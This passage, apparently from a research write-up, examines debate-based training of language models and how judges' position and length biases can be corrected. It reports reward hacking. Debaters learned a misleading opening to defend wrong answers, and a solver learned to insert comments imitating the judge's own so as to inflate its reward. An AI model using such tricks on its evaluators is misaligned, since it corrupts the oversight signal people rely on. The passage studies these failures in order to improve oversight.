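*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which trains no debaters, also gives the two sides different roles. When the roles differ, a judge's bias towards one speaker becomes a bias towards accepting or rejecting answers. The paper argues that accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake in training, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. In the three of its five model pairings where debate helped, adding a critic reduced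 acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and hardly changed rejection of right ones.

Kenton and colleagues had the model play both roles, but this did not keep the game balanced. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer arguments. The model's average reward over the two roles would still have been one half, before penalties. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but left Bob less room to explain subtle errors.

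With these limits, debate training reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% on new problems, compared with 72.6% for training on a judge's verdicts without a critic. So debate can improve training even without exchanging the order, if something else limits the judge's biases.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, verdicts stayed more accurate with a third turn in which Alice answered Bob. The extra turn gave the judge more information, but it also moved the last word from Bob to Alice, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. A version in which Bob replies once more would help separate them.

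Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred. Only this part of their work had two interchangeable slots, but they don't report how they ordered the solutions. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. Slot bias alone probably didn't cause this, since a model can't learn to get its solution shown first. The researchers attribute the result to the judge preferring solutions for reasons other than correctness.

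| Study | Order in training | Sides in training | Both orders judged in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan | Random | One model argues for both answers | No, according to the pseudocode |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Random | One model argues for both answers | Not reported |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Solver first, critic second | One model plays both roles | Not reported |

### Training the judge to ignore the slot

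Researchers can train the judge itself to avoid position bias instead of correcting its verdicts afterward. Cai and colleagues list this approach among the existing remedies. In the simplest version, the trainer takes questions with known answers, puts each correct answer in a random slot, and trains the judge to predict which answer is correct. The slot then contains no information about the correct answer, so a judge that relies on it makes worse predictions.

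Radhakrishnan trained a judge on known answers while training the debaters. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A second judge, trained on the same questions but without the arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge hadn't simply learned to guess answers from the questions. The update reports accuracy but not flips, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from reduced slot bias.

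Training the judge also stopped a trick that Radhakrishnan's debaters had learned for defending wrong answers. They would begin by admitting that the correct answer looked right at first glance, then claim that a closer look favoured their own. A presentation swap would not remove this opening, because it moves with the argument. A judge that keeps training on known answers can learn to treat it as a sign of a wrong answer.

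Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on human verdicts, then kept it unchanged while they trained the debaters. The judge became more accurate, and its confidence matched its accuracy better. They don't report a flip rate with these results.

A trainer could also reward the judge directly for giving the same answer in both orders. This works on questions that nobody can check, but it can teach the judge to rely on content features.

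The table gives the average scores, under three possible rewards, of two hypothetical judges without slot bias. One reads carefully and is right 62.2% of the time, and its verdicts in the two orders are independent. The other always picks the longer argument, which is on the correct side in half the debates.

| Reward for a pair of verdicts | Careful judge | Length judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the verdicts agree | 0.53 | 1.00 |
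| 1 if both verdicts are right | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| The share of the verdicts that are right | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Rewarding a judge for giving the same verdict in both orders favours one that ignores the evidence and picks the longer argument, since the longer argument is the same in either order. Rewarding it only when both verdicts are right uses known answers but still favours the length judge, because the careful judge's random errors often make one of the two verdicts wrong. The careful judge could overcome this disadvantage by always giving its more probable verdict, but a judge in training may learn to pick the longer argument first. Rewarding the share of right verdicts favours the careful judge from the start. It also discourages slot bias, which would lower the careful judge's score from 0.62 to 0.575.

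Even the third reward can give the judge a content bias if longer arguments happen to be right more often on the training questions. Favouring length then helps the judge pick right answers until the debaters learn to write longer arguments for wrong answers too.

Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 model judges in both orders. They point out that removing position effects doesn't by itself make a judge's preferences match human ones. A trainer therefore needs to check the judge's verdicts against known answers during training, as well as against each other.

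Kenton and colleagues checked their judge this way, using known answers that they kept out of the rewards. When they trained a solver without a critic, its reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less closely related to correctness. The solver had learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's own, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. A judge misled by such comments wherever they appeared would still pass any test of consistency between orders.
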